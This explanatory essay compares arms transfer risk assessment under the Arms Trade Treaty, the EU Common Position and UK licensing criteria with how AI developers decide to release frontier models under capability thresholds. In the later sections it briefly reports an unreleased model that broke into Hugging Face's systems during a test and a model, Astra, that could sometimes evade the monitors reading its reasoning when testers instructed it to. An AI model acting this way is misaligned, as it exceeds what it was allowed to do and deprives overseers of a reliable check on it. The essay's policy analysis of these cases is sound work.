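# Arms transfer risk assessment as a model for frontier AI release decisions

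## What arms export licensing and AI release decisions have in common, and where they differ

An arms export licence is a government's permission to send weapons or other military equipment to a buyer abroad. Before granting one, officials try to judge what will happen to the goods after they leave, such as whether the buyer's soldiers will use them against civilians or a depot commander will sell them to a militia. The best-known international rules for that judgement are in the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) of 2013, which obliges its members to refuse an export if the risk of serious harm is "overriding", a word the treaty does not define.

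When companies finish a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of the day, they must make a similar judgement about who may use it and on what terms. Most users will want help with software, schoolwork or research, but a few may want help with breaking into computer networks or growing a pathogen. Like a licensing official, the developer must decide before any of this happens, knows little about what the recipients intend, and sometimes cannot reverse the decision. States have licensed arms for decades and have built up a long record of rules, cases and mistakes. How much of that record applies to AI depends on how similar the two decisions are.

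### How a state decides on a licence

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell 200 armoured vehicles to another country's interior ministry. It applies to its own government's licensing authority, stating the goods, the quantity, the end user (the body intended to use them) and the purpose, such as border patrol. Officials check the vehicles against a control list, which sets out the items that need a licence. They also examine the buyer's papers, especially the end-user certificate, in which the buyer declares that it will use the goods itself for the stated purpose. In the European Union, this step is a legal requirement. The Council of the European Union's *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2008) allows member states to grant a licence only with "reliable prior knowledge of end use" in the destination country.

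Several ministries then take part in the decision. In the United Kingdom, the Export Control Joint Unit combines expertise from the business, foreign and defence ministries, according to its *Strategic Export Controls* website. This mix is useful because defence officials know what an armoured vehicle can do, while diplomats may know what the recipient country's interior ministry did to protesters at the last election. Officials compare the case with published criteria, and the government issues the licence, issues it with conditions or refuses it.

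The UK refuses few export licences. *UK publishes strategic export control licensing statistics* (O'Kane, 2025) reports 11,415 decisions on standard individual licences in 2024, with 95% issued and 5% refused. That rate doesn't show how strict the system is, because exporters have little reason to apply for a licence they expect to be refused. Officials also handle most applications fairly quickly, completing 60% of individual applications within 20 working days in 2024, according to the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024*.

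Some exports are not assessed individually. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls 2025* has two annexes on general licences, which let exporters ship specified goods to specified destinations without applying each time.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The UN General Assembly adopted the ATT on 2 April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, and the treaty entered into force on 24 December 2014 (ATT Secretariat, *Treaty Status*). *The Arms Trade Treaty* (United Nations, 2013) covers eight categories of conventional arms, from battle tanks and warships to small arms and light weapons. Members must also control exports of ammunition for these weapons, and of parts in a form that lets a buyer assemble the weapons.

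Three articles matter most for risk assessment. Article 6 prohibits members outright from authorising a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or their other treaty obligations, or one that they know would be used to commit genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. It applies to imports, transit and brokering as well as exports.

Article 7 governs exports that Article 6 does not prohibit. The exporting state first assesses whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether someone could use them to commit or facilitate serious violations of the laws of war or of human rights, or offences under treaties on terrorism and organised crime. It must take into account the risk of serious gender-based violence and of serious violence against women and children. It then considers measures that might reduce the risks, such as programmes agreed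 with the importing state. If it still finds an overriding risk, it must refuse the export. If new information arrives after the state grants the licence, the treaty encourages it to reassess but does not require it to.

Article 11 deals with diversion, the passing of an item to an unauthorised user or use. The exporting state must assess the risk of diversion and consider ways to reduce it, but here refusal is only one of the possible measures listed.

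Each member applies Articles 6 and 7 of the treaty through its own licensing office, and no international body can overrule it. Beijer (2021), in *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty*, recalls that governments had little interest in a higher authority interpreting the criteria in individual cases. Exporting states wanted to keep that right, and states chose vague terms for the two articles to leave themselves room to decide. Lustgarten (2015), in *The Arms Trade Treaty*, concluded that efforts to make the treaty work must concentrate on domestic law and administration.

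The ATT has many members, but several of the largest arms exporters and importers are not among them. The ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026) on the August 2026 conference counts 118 states parties and 25 further signatories. The United States has signed, but it told the UN in July 2019 that it does not intend to join. Israel and Türkiye have signed without ratifying, and Russia has not signed. According to *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026), these four states supplied 55% of the world's exports of major arms in 2021–25, and the United States alone supplied 42%. The five largest importers (Ukraine, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Pakistan) are also outside the treaty.

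Beijer hoped that consistent practice among members would become a norm that non-members would find awkward to break. By his figures, the large exporters outside the treaty accounted for 62% of arms exports in 2016–20. Their share has since fallen slightly, mainly because Russian exports collapsed, and none of them has joined.

### The European, British and American systems

The EU's Common Position of 2008 requires member states to assess each application case by case against eight criteria, but each state makes the final decision. The Brussels Times (2026), in *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade*, reported more than 31,000 licences in 2024, worth nearly €316 billion. A state that refuses a licence must tell the others why. For the next three years, any member state that wants to approve an essentially identical deal must first consult the state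 that refused, and must explain its decision if it goes ahead. The rules also cover software and technology sent electronically.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025) rewrote the criteria in April 2025. It added the ATT to the obligations under Criterion One and gender-based violence to Criterion Two. Under Criterion Seven, officials must now consider whether the recipient can protect the technology as well as use it. The criteria differ a good deal in force:

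| Criterion | Subject | Duty of the licensing state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Embargoes, weapons treaties and other international commitments | Refuse if the export would be inconsistent with them |
| 2 | Human rights and the laws of war | Refuse if there is a clear risk of repression or other serious violations |
| 3 | Tension or armed conflict inside the destination country | Refuse if the export would provoke, prolong or aggravate it |
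| 4 | Regional peace | Refuse if there is a clear risk of aggression or of a territorial claim by force |
| 5 | Security of member states and their allies | Take into account |
| 6 | The buyer's record on terrorism, alliances and international law | Take into account |
| 7 | Diversion and unwanted re-export | Consider eight listed factors |
| 8 | The destination's economy and development | Take into account |

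Britain kept eight similar criteria after it left the EU. The UK government announced the current version, the Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, to Parliament in 2021 as guidance under the Export Control Act 2002. They cover software, technology and technical assistance as well as hardware. *UK announces measures to rework export control regime*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the new Criterion Two widened the grounds for refusal to include a clear risk that someone may use the items to "facilitate" internal repression. "Clear risk" is usually considered an easier standard to meet than "overriding risk", so a state that applies it should refuse more often.

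The United States, the largest arms exporter, decides on arms exports under its own statute, the Arms Export Control Act. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which include the US Munitions List. A company needs the department's approval to export anything on the list, or to help or train a foreigner to develop, produce or use a listed item. Many large sales instead go from government to government through a programme the Defense Department runs, and the executive must notify Congress of the biggest ones in advance.

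### Three ways to release a model

A trained model's capabilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. A release decision is therefore largely about whether the weights leave the developer's computers and, if they stay, who may send requests to the model.

The narrowest route is vetted access. The developer or a government checks each user's identity and purpose and admits only those who pass, such as security researchers at a known institution.

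Access through an application programming interface (API) is much broader. Customers send requests to a model that runs on the provider's machines. Almost anyone with an account can use it, but the provider can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and cut a user off.

The third route is an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that nobody can recall such a model. Users can also cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. Özcan et al. add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

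At an AI company, executives decide whether to release a model. Staff test it and report to them, but the executives are also thinking about a launch date, competitors and revenue. Many developers now tie the decision to a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards the results trigger. These frameworks usually use capability thresholds. For instance, if a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the framework may require stronger safeguards or rule out release.

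A framework of this kind is AI's closest equivalent to licensing criteria, but as of July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no common industry standard for when to publish weights. Meta had a framework but released its most advanced open-weight models of that year without publishing an assessment against it. The French company Mistral offered only a scheme for moderating inputs, with no further capability testing. Outsiders could not verify whether any company followed its own policy.

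### Four differences that matter

The first contrast is between law and company policy. Breaching British export controls is a crime, and the Export Control Joint Unit's *UK strategic export controls* guidance lists seizure, fines and prison among the penalties. Perhaps more important, the manufacturer of the 200 vehicles cannot grant its own licence, whereas an AI developer mostly decides for itself whether to release a model.

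Arms export licensing and AI release decisions are more alike than they first appear. Governments also have an interest in arms sales, and the Common Position lets EU states consider their commercial interests, provided these do not affect how they apply the criteria. AI developers, for their part, have begun to face legal duties. The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice shows them how to comply. But AI still has no equivalent of the system through which EU states tell each other which arms exports they have refused. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release.

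Much of an arms export assessment concerns one buyer's record, alliances and control of its own depots. An AI developer who grants vetted access can ask similar questions about the recipient. A developer who opens an API knows far less about its users, and one who publishes weights knows nothing about most of the people who will download them. An open-weight release could therefore not get a licence under the EU's standard, which requires reliable prior knowledge of end use.

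The number of users also affects the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each user independently has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting serious misuse. A licence for one such user would look very safe, but with five million users, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^5,000,000, or more than 99%. Because somebody is very likely to attempt misuse after almost any mass release, the chance of an attempt cannot separate good releases from bad ones. The developer has to assess the marginal risk, which is the harm such people could do with the release that they could not have done with other tools.

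Arms are also countable. Vehicles have serial numbers, and buyers need spare parts when they break down, which gives the supplier some leverage for years. Even so, control after delivery is weak. Beijer notes that a certificate of delivery shows that the arms reached the right user but gives no long-term assurance against re-export. Model weights are even harder to control, because a copy costs almost nothing and the original owner loses nothing by sharing it. Contract terms help little. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work although the licence forbade it. API access, however, gives the provider more control than arms exporters have, because the model never leaves the provider's premises and the provider can see each request and end the service within minutes.

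Finally, a general-purpose model has far more uses than a weapon, so withholding it affects more people. If a government refuses to license the 200 vehicles, the loss falls mainly on one buyer and one manufacturer. If a developer withholds a model, a great many people lose a tool they would have used to write code or study. The size of that loss is uncertain for open weights in particular. Özcan and colleagues found little direct evidence of their economic effects and had to infer them from related cases such as open-source software, though they expect real benefits.

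Article 7 of the ATT allows for benefits, since an export may "contribute to" peace and security. Beijer welcomes this as an honest account of how governments already decide, and gives examples such as correcting a military imbalance or honouring an alliance. But these benefits are military and diplomatic. Article 7 includes no method for weighing a cheaper route to new medicines against a somewhat higher chance of an epidemic, and a developer who adopted it unchanged would have to ignore most of the case for release.

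### Dual-use controls, a closer relative

Dual-use controls, which are separate from arms export law, cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them under the Export Administration Regulations, while the State Department controls arms exports. The EU also has separate rules for the two, but member states must apply the arms criteria to listed dual-use items when they have serious grounds to believe that the end user will be a military or internal security force.

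CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued during the Biden administration, before the US export controls of June 2026, that the American dual-use rules already reach some uses of AI. It pointed to the "catch-all" provisions, which prohibit exporting any US-origin item, listed or not, without a licence if the exporter knows that it will help someone develop, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability, and deliberately avoiding finding out is no defence. The bureau can also tell a company that a particular transaction needs a licence, even if the item normally wouldn't.

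Dual-use export controls fit AI better than the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) does in some respects. Dual-use officials routinely handle products that most buyers want for harmless purposes. The catch-all provisions depend on what the user will do with the item, so officials don't have to decide whether a language model is a weapon. The provisions also apply to software as readily as to physical goods. However, they are narrow, and the end uses that CSET lists do not include attacks on computer networks, which are one of the main worries about current models.

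They also depend on knowledge of a particular end use, and a developer who publishes model weights may have no reason to suspect any particular user. For software that is already public, CSET looks instead to controls on the conduct of "US persons", a term that includes companies. An American who uses a downloaded model to help make a biological weapon breaks the law wherever the model came from, but these controls may not cover a foreigner who does the same abroad with a foreign-made model.

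## Refusals that come before any weighing: treaty prohibitions and capability thresholds

The first step in assessing an arms transfer is to ask whether the law forbids it outright. If it does, officials need not consider what the buyer would gain, and no promise from the buyer or condition on the licence can make the transfer lawful. In the ATT, this step is Article 6, which has three parts.

### Embargoes and other treaties

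Article 6(1) is the easiest to apply because officials mostly need to know what the goods are and where they are going. It prohibits a state from authorising a transfer that would violate binding UN Security Council measures, especially arms embargoes. In *Prohibitions and Export Assessment*, Vestner (2019) studied 58 national reports and the laws and policies of 20 states. He found that governments generally enforce this prohibition through sanctions laws and lists and seldom repeat the treaty's wording.

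Article 6(2) forbids a transfer that would violate the state's "relevant international obligations" under agreements it has joined, in particular those on arms transfers and trafficking. The clearest cases are the conventions that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A member of the mine convention may not sell mines for use, regardless of the buyer's conduct.

Lawyers disagree about whether the prohibition also covers obligations under human rights treaties. Naser, Ramos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Arms transfer prohibitions due to human rights violations abroad* that it does. The words "in particular" imply that other agreements also matter, and on the day the UN adopted the ATT, Mexico declared on behalf of 98 states that the prohibition included human rights obligations. Others object that such a broad reading would put too many transfers in breach.

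Even if human rights treaties are relevant, Article 6(2) prohibits a transfer only if it would violate the exporting state's own obligations, and these treaties mainly protect people within a state's territory or jurisdiction. Naser and colleagues discuss *Tugar v. Italy* (1995), brought by an Iraqi mine clearer who had stepped on a mine that an Italian company supplied to Iraq. The European Commission of Human Rights rejected the claim because it found the link between his injury and Italy's failure to regulate arms transfers "too remote". Naser and colleagues want courts to interpret jurisdiction more broadly. Until courts do, Article 6(2) will stop few transfers that a weapons treaty does not already ban.

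Naser and colleagues also suggest that the "agreements" in Article 6(2) could include other binding instruments, such as the EU's Common Position. If they are right, an EU state that ignored one of the Common Position's mandatory refusal criteria would breach the treaty's absolute prohibition as well as EU rules.

### What a state has to know

Article 6(3) applies if a state "has knowledge at the time of authorization" that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, attacks directed against civilians, or other war crimes defined in treaties the state has joined. The treaty does not define "knowledge."

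The restrictive reading that Vestner describes requires the state to actually know that the crimes will happen. Under the wider reading, constructive knowledge is enough, meaning that the state knew or should have known. Wilful blindness, where a government suspects the truth and avoids confirming it, falls between the two. American dual-use law already treats an exporter who does this as having knowledge.

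The choice can decide a case. Suppose UN investigators have reported that the interior ministry seeking the 200 armoured vehicles used similar ones to drive thousands of villagers from their homes. The ministry denies this and says the new vehicles will patrol a border in another province.

If the treaty requires actual knowledge, Article 6(3) probably does not apply. Officials know about the bad record and the denial, but they don't know what will happen to these particular vehicles. If wilful blindness counts, the answer depends partly on the officials' own conduct. They would risk a finding of wilful blindness if, for instance, their embassy had offered to visit the province and they had told it not to. If constructive knowledge counts, the question is whether a competent government with the same reports would have realised that the vehicles were going to be used in the next expulsion.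 It might well have, in which case the state must refuse the transfer.

Even on the widest reading, the prohibition applies only if the state knew, or should have known, that someone *would* use the arms for the listed crimes. An official who puts the chance at 40% has identified a serious risk, but it is hard to call that knowledge.

A government that adopts the restrictive reading can therefore assess the same evidence under Article 7. There it may consider the vehicles' benefits and ways to reduce the danger, and must refuse only if it finds an overriding risk. This reading also gives officials a reason not to investigate, because the prohibition depends on what they know.

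The effect is greater for transit and brokering, because Article 7 covers only exports. If the vehicles only pass through a state's port and Article 6 does not apply, Article 7 does not require that state to assess the transfer. Vestner found that states generally do not do standard risk assessments for transit, trans-shipment or brokering, though he thinks even a limited check should normally reveal a possible breach of Article 6.

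Many governments do not run a separate test for Article 6(3). Vestner found that they mostly apply it through national export criteria on serious violations of human rights and the laws of war, much like those in Article 7. He considers this sufficient, since genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes are all serious violations of this kind. That seems right for the EU, where governments must refuse a transfer if there is a clear risk of serious violations. It is less reassuring where national criteria let officials weigh violations against the benefits of a sale, because they can then weigh the crimes in Article 6 in the same way.

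### The thresholds of four AI developers

Capability thresholds work similarly in an AI developer's release decision. The company checks whether a model can do anything dangerous enough to rule out ordinary release before it considers how useful the model would be.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 26 May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind published version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, and Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. The table puts their thresholds in plain words.

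| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model gives people with basic training real help in making a known weapon | It automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | It helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or completes the work without human help | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
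| Anthropic | Lower threshold (CB-1): help with weapons of known kinds. Higher threshold (CB-2): help with new kinds | No formal threshold in the versions in force until February 2026 | Safeguards; Anthropic has released models past the lower threshold |
| Google DeepMind | It helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm | Release only after an internal body accepts the safety case |
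| Meta | It helps bring about a catastrophe, for example by putting known weapons within reach of less skilled people | The same, for example by breaking into a well-protected company network unaided | High risk: no release until Meta has reduced the risk. Critical risk: development stops |

Most of these thresholds set conditions for release. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had crossed a threshold once the required safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment had shown they were enough. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it.

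Meta's February 2025 wording came closest to a prohibition, since it said Meta would not release a high-risk model, but this bar too applied only until the company had reduced the risk. A model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario, so the classification could depend on what rivals had already released.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology measures the help a model gives against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, so a new model can still meet the threshold even if last year's models were nearly as helpful. OpenAI's framework separately covers what to do when a rival releases something dangerous.

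### Astra crosses OpenAI's highest threshold

OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for the first time in the summer of 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

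Eleven days later OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework itself. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company thought the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. One reason was Astra, and the other was that during a test a different, unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

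By 1 September OpenAI was sure of Astra's cyber capabilities. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. The announcement also called Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model widely two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI had said that only a small group of testers would at first be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

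The framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach was more limited. It paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August. OpenAI wrote the missing standard and decided for itself that it had met it, which an exporter facing a UN embargo cannot do.

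The threshold still led OpenAI to add monitoring, which Constantin reports increases the computing needed by about 20%. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one in twelve for other safeguards, such as automatic filters, to catch. The monitors that read Astra's reasoning are one of those safeguards, but they had become less dependable. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade them when testers told it to.

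OpenAI's strictest threshold delayed a release by some weeks and changed its terms, but did not prevent it. Whether that was enough depends on how well the safeguards work, which is not a factor under Article 6.

### Anthropic's higher biology threshold

Anthropic has had to decide what to do with a model that seems close to a threshold but has not clearly crossed it. In 2026 it released one model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic concluded that the model had crossed CB-1, the threshold for known kinds of weapon, but not CB-2, the threshold for new kinds.

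The company nevertheless added protections in response to both, as *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. The post proposes keeping the two thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to weapon-making a model has removed. This would at least make visible a judgement the company already makes. With only two thresholds, a reader can't tell a model that has barely passed CB-1 from one that is nearly at CB-2.

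In November 2026 Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2 either. It was already treating another model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached CB-1, according to that model's September 2026 system card. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement on Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

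If Mowshowitz is right, a threshold can fail without anyone breaking the policy. The company tests the model, finds it below the threshold and releases it with safeguards meant for a weaker model. Extra protections for models below the threshold, like those on Mythos 5, reduce that danger somewhat. A company can also revise its threshold, as Anthropic did for novel weapons in May 2026 to fit the threat better. That may well have been an improvement, but no single government can redraft Article 6 this way.

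In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a separate threshold, for automating AI research. But it said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

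When in doubt, the developers have been more cautious than the treaty requires. The prohibition in Article 6(3) applies only if the state has knowledge, so doubt alone does not trigger it. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out a dangerous capability, and Anthropic prepared its sabotage report without concluding that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. But a developer that does find the capability usually adds safeguards and goes ahead, whereas a state that has the knowledge must refuse the transfer.

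### What the recipient will do and what the item can do

The prohibition in Article 6(3) depends on how the buyer will use the weapons, while a capability threshold depends on what the item can do. The same rifle may therefore be lawful to send to one army and forbidden to another, and even quite ordinary weapons are forbidden if the state knows the buyer will commit atrocities with them. Astra, however, is at OpenAI's Critical level whether a hospital or a criminal gang is using it.

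Arms law also has rules of the second kind. The mine and cluster munitions conventions, which Article 6(2) brings into the treaty, ban weapons because of what they do, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as destroying them. AI developers have made no equivalent promise never to release a particular class of model.

A test based on conduct needs a recipient whom someone can examine. A developer publishing open weights has no such recipient, but can be almost certain that somebody will attempt serious misuse. If Article 6(3) applied to such misuse and treated this statistical certainty as knowledge, it would forbid almost every mass release of a model that could help with the listed crimes. If it required the developer to know about a particular user, it would forbid almost none. Neither reading would help a developer tell a dangerous model from a fairly harmless one, but a capability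 threshold can.

Capability thresholds miss dangerous customers. The interior ministry from the earlier example might ask an AI company for a model to identify protesters from videos and draw up arrest lists. The model wouldn't need to know advanced biology or be able to break into a power station. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so the ministry's plan would probably fall outside its thresholds. OpenAI says it has other safeguards for lesser harms, but its threshold framework would not stop the sale. An arms licensing official, by contrast, would have to consider the ministry's record.

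Some developers now assess the user as well as the model. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and advanced users must apply for access. These measures work only while the model stays on the company's computers.

Both kinds of test can also come too late when they apply only to transfer or release. The model that broke into Hugging Face had not reached any customer. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring it because the company had underestimated what it could do.

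## The overriding-risk test and its competing readings

If Article 6 does not forbid an export, officials assess it under Article 7. They can consider the weapons' possible benefits and attach conditions, and they must refuse the export only if an overriding risk remains. Few buyers are under embargo or openly planning atrocities, so most hard cases depend on Article 7 and on how a government interprets "overriding".

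### Article 7 in order

Officials start with peace and security. Casey-Maslen, Clapham and colleagues (2016), in *Art.7 Export and Export Assessment*, point out that the treaty does not limit this to international peace, so a government may also count its own security and presumably the buyer's. They think a government must refuse an export if it concludes that the export would, on balance, undermine peace and security. A positive contribution has to come from the particular weapons on order. Officials would have to explain what the 200 armoured vehicles would do at the buyer's border, beyond showing that the buyer has a border to defend.

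They then consider four kinds of harm: serious violations of the laws of war, serious violations of human rights law, terrorism offences and organised crime offences. Terrorism and organised crime offences count only if the exporting state has joined the treaty that defines them. A single violation is enough, and the weapon need not inflict the harm directly if it could "facilitate" it. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Interpreting the Arms Trade Treaty* (2019) gives an example close to the interior ministry case. Armoured vehicles that carry detainees to a prison where gender-based violence is occurring facilitate that violence, even if nobody fires from them.

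The treaty uses different verbs for these two steps. Officials assess whether the arms *would* contribute to peace and security or undermine them, but only whether someone *could* use them for one of the four harms. The clinic infers that a government needs to be more certain about the effect on peace and security than about the harms. An official's hope that the vehicles will calm a border region is not enough to show that they would contribute to peace and security.

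A government must next consider measures that would reduce the risks, though it need not adopt any. Common examples are end-user certificates, inspections after delivery, help with guarding depots, and training in human rights and the laws of war. Vestner found that states rely mostly on end-user certificates. They rarely use measures aimed directly at the harms in Article 7, such as training or reform of the police and army, because they lack the resources. Training also works slowly, if at all, while the vehicles may arrive within months.

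Some governments understand mitigation more loosely. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024), a non-binding account of how members apply the two articles, records that some delegations counted their own in-depth analysis of an application as risk mitigation. Such analysis may improve the decision, but it does not change how the interior ministry behaves.

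After considering mitigation, the government must refuse the export if it "determines that there is an overriding risk" of any of the negative consequences. Casey-Maslen and colleagues note that this wording gives the exporting state a good deal of discretion. The state must still act in good faith, so its decision has to be reasonable and should not be manifestly unfounded.

Article 7(4) separately covers gender-based violence and violence against women and children. Officials must take this risk into account, but it can require them to refuse a transfer only if the violence would also amount to one of the four listed harms. Casey-Maslen and colleagues call this a "slightly messy compromise". Some delegations had wanted a separate criterion, while the Holy See and states from the Middle East and North Africa opposed one. The condition may exclude few cases in practice. The Harvard clinic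 argues that gender-based violence is always serious, and that it violates human rights law whenever state agents commit it or the state fails to take adequate steps against private offenders.

Article 7(7) only encourages states to reassess an export if they learn new information after granting the licence, although Kologlu (2022), in *The Arms Trade Treaty*, notes that months or even years can pass between authorisation and shipment. Vestner found that states can usually suspend a licence, so most could act on such information if they chose to.

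### How "overriding" entered the treaty

In the early drafts, a "substantial" risk was enough for refusal. Under the chair's draft of July 2011, a state could not authorise a transfer if there was a substantial risk of any of eight outcomes, including diversion and serious violations of human rights.

The word "overriding" appeared a year later, in the draft of 3 July 2012, where it described a presumption, not the risk. The draft kept substantial risk as the trigger but weakened the consequence. A substantial risk that someone would use the arms for serious violations of international law created an "overriding presumption against authorization". A substantial risk of other bad outcomes, such as corruption or organised crime, created a "strong presumption". A government could overcome either presumption and approve the export.

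Delegates argued about this for much of the month. Acheson (2012), who followed the talks for the peace organisation WILPF, described a "battle" on 19 July over whether a substantial risk should lead to automatic denial. According to ATT Monitor (2012), most delegations wanted the words "shall not authorize", but the revised draft issued the next day still contained only a presumption.

The draft of 26 July gave those delegations the firm duty they wanted but changed the condition that triggered it. Under the new text, a state "shall not authorize" the export if it finds an "overriding risk". Supporters of a strong treaty seem to have given up a clearer condition in exchange for the firm duty.

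Several states tried to bring back "substantial" or a similar word. Casey-Maslen and colleagues report that at least one influential state wanted to remain able to arm governments under pressure, and in certain cases even armed groups, despite the risk of misuse. The dispute continued at the final conference in March 2013, where Acheson (2013), in *A meaningful ATT is our "overriding" priority*, listed the word "overriding" as one of two issues that would largely determine whether the treaty was worth having. The word stayed in the text, which was negotiated by consensus, a rule that in Kologlu's view gave every state a practical veto and favoured those least interested in a strong agreement.

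The overriding-risk test had caused so much trouble that the drafters left it out of Article 11, on diversion, to avoid repeating the debate. Article 11 therefore contains no duty to refuse.

### What governments say it means

Only three of the treaty's 118 parties have made formal declarations about the word "overriding", according to the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* status list. New Zealand declares that it must refuse an export that carries a "substantial risk" of any of the negative consequences, restoring the term the negotiators had dropped. Switzerland and Liechtenstein say they must refuse whenever one of the consequences is more likely than not, even after mitigation.

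In their declarations, Switzerland and Liechtenstein state that overriding risk "encompasses" cases where the probability of harm is above 50%. This commits them to refuse those transfers, but they may also refuse transfers when the probability is lower.

The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation asked all members how they understood the treaty's key terms, and 20 states replied. Their readings of "overriding risk" included "substantial risk", "clear risk", "high" potential, "very likely" and "more likely than not". Some states called a risk overriding if they could not mitigate it sufficiently, or at all. The group's guide does not recommend any of these readings because it is meant to describe practice, not to establish a single interpretation.

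The readings set very different thresholds. Many people would call a 15% chance of a massacre a clear or substantial risk, but it falls far short of "more likely than not". National laws don't resolve the difference. Vestner found that they rarely specify what "clear", "high" or "substantial" means or how to measure it.

Vestner also found a mismatch between what governments claim and what their rules allow. Many say they refuse an export whenever the risk reaches a certain level, whatever the advantages of the sale. Yet many national rules let officials consider benefits, including the health of the country's own defence industry, without requiring them to put the risk first. The EU, for example, requires member states only to take its criterion on terrorism and organised crime into account. Vestner argues that if "overriding" means a fixed level of risk, a duty only to consider the risk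 falls short of the treaty, which would require refusal once the risk reaches that level.

### Three readings and one licence

Symbols make the disagreement easier to see. Let *p* be the probability that a listed harm will follow if the government approves the export without conditions. Let *m* be the share of that probability that conditions remove, so the residual probability is *p*(1 − *m*). Let *H* be the size of the harm if it happens, and *B* the export's contribution to peace and security, measured in the same units. The treaty contains no such formulas, and officials would struggle to put numbers on any of these quantities.

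Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that the interior ministry will use the 200 armoured vehicles in a serious violation of human rights. Inspections and delivery in batches would cut this to 12%, so *p* = 0.20 and *m* = 0.4. They put the harm at 100 and the benefit of a better-guarded border at 15. All these figures are invented.

| Reading | Refuse if | Figures for this licence | Decision |
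|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, set at 10% | *p*(1 − *m*) ≥ 0.10 | 0.12 | Refuse |
| Threshold, set at "more likely than not" | *p*(1 − *m*) > 0.50 | 0.12 | Approve |
| Balancing | *p*(1 − *m*)*H* > *B* | 12 against 15 | Approve |
| Mitigation, if conditions must at least halve the risk | *m* < 0.5 | 0.4 | Refuse |

Under the **threshold reading**, officials refuse a transfer if the residual probability reaches a fixed level, *t*. New Zealand, Switzerland and Liechtenstein read the treaty this way but set different levels. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers a threshold of "clear" or "substantial" risk consistent with the treaty's purpose of reducing human suffering. This reading is attractive because it leaves out *B*, so a government cannot excuse a likely atrocity by pointing to a valuable alliance.

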